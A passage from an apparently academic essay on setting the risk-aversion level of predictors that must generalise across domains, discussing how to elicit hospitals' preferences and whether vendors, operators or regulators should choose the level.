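In the digit experiment, a high λ reflects a belief that the new domain is unlike most of the training domains, not a dislike of risk. The running example can invite the same confusion between belief and risk aversion. An operator who knows that their hospital has s = 10 needs b = 0.17 and gets it by setting λ to about 0.97, although they face no uncertainty about the domain. An operator who knows that s = 1 needs b = 0.67, which no λ gives, since b never exceeds 0.55.

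These operators should be able to enter what they know about s directly, or let the predictor estimate s from unlabeled records. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes similar methods for robots, which change the superquantile level as the robot moves, for example according to how close obstacles are, without retraining. It also warns that such signals can miss hidden risks when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Similarly, the hospital's estimate of s from unlabeled records can miss the risk if X2 loses its link to Y but keeps its usual variance.

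*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses one parameter for how strongly a decision-maker avoids bad outcomes when the probabilities are known, and another for how strongly they guard against not knowing which distribution is right. A single λ cannot express both attitudes. For example, a hospital might accept a known 1% failure rate but refuse a predictor whose failure rate could be anything from 0 to 10%.

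### Asking people how cautious they want to be

*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* concedes that operators may struggle to state their level of risk aversion. Few doctors could say whether they want λ = 0.8 or λ = 0.9, but they may find it easier to choose between two concrete outcomes. Using figures from the failure-cost calculation, we could ask them whether the hospital would prefer a mean risk of 0.90 with a 1.56% chance of failure or a mean risk of 1.04 with a 0.23% chance. Choosing the second option implies that the hospital considers a failure worse than about 10 units of risk. A follow-up question about the 0.99-quantile predictor would show whether it considers a failure worse than 180 units.

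*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) automates this kind of questioning for a related preference, which is how much vagueness a user accepts in exchange for fewer errors. The vagueness comes from classifiers that can answer with a set of labels when they are unsure. In each round, the procedure selects real examples on which a user with a preference in the middle of the remaining range would find a precise classifier and a vaguer one equally good. The user's choice between the two then rules out about half of the range. On six datasets, each round needed 4 to 12 examples, and five rounds needed 32 to 42 in total. But the users were simulated and always answered according to a fixed preference, so the test does not show whether real people would be as consistent.

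Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes people make when choosing between two distributions of losses. They start with a list of possible risk measures, which can include quantiles, and give each the same probability. After each choice, they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

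For example, suppose the list contains only the 0.9-quantile and the 0.9-superquantile. Predictor A's risk is 1 at 92% of hospitals and 10 at the rest, and predictor B's risk is 2 everywhere. A is better by the quantile (1 against 2), and B is better by the superquantile (2 against 8.2). If people answer according to their true preference 80% of the time, a choice of B raises the probability that the superquantile is the person's true risk measure from 50% to 80%. A second, independent answer that fits the superquantile raises it to 94%. Liu, Liu and Wei prove that under mild conditions the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The result requires the person's true risk measure to be on the list.

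Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people give rare bad events more weight than their probability warrants. A method that assumes expected utility will produce wrong estimates of their preferences. If a hospital reacts to failures as if they were three times as common as they are, it will choose the 0.9-quantile predictor once a failure costs more than 3.3 units, and the vendor will conclude that the cost is above 10. In preliminary experiments on robot navigation, a model that allows for this tendency recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users much more accurately.

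Whether to correct for the exaggerated weight people give to a disaster is partly a moral question, because that weight may be a mistake about probability or may express how much they mind the disaster.

Some uncertainty about preferences will remain after any reasonable number of questions. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) keeps every preference that fits the answers so far and uses the one that gives the highest measure of risk. This applies the minimax rule to preferences instead of domains, and it can be too cautious for the same reason.

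### Who should decide

The argument for letting the operator choose is that a hospital knows how many alerts its staff can handle and what happens when the model misses a patient, and the vendor doesn't. One setting also may not suit every hospital. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* concludes that hospitals must tailor both the models and the thresholds. Hospitals already make a choice similar to setting λ when they set an alert threshold, and the same default can have very different effects in different hospitals. The threshold differs from λ, though, because it trades missed cases against false alarms within one hospital.

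Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar conclusion about forecasters who can give only a range of probabilities. Such a forecaster often cannot tell which report is best, because one report scores better under some probabilities in the range and another under others. In their solution, the decision-maker first tells the forecaster how likely they are to use each rule for combining the probabilities, such as averaging them or assuming the worst. The decision-maker does not reveal the exact rule, because a forecaster who knew it could exploit it. The attitude to uncertainty therefore comes from the person who will act on the forecast.

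The vendor and the hospital could have the same conversation before training, which would often make an adjustable network unnecessary. Eastwood and colleagues' quantile risk minimization suits this conversation because its level is a share of hospitals, which both sides can understand. If the customers are unknown or want different things, the vendor can train predictors for several levels.

The vendor remains responsible even when the operator sets the level, because the vendor chooses the training domains, the family of criteria and the default setting, which many operators will probably keep. The operator may also not be the one who gets hurt. A company that runs a prompt classifier gets complaints from customers about false alarms, while a harmful prompt that the classifier misses may hurt someone outside the company. If such a company sets the level alone, it will tend not to be cautious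 enough, so the people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in the highest failure rate it may accept.

For each setting on the slider from 0 to 1, the vendor should give whoever decides the average risk, the risk at every test site and the number of sites where the predictor failed. A hospital can then compare the settings without needing to know what a superquantile is.
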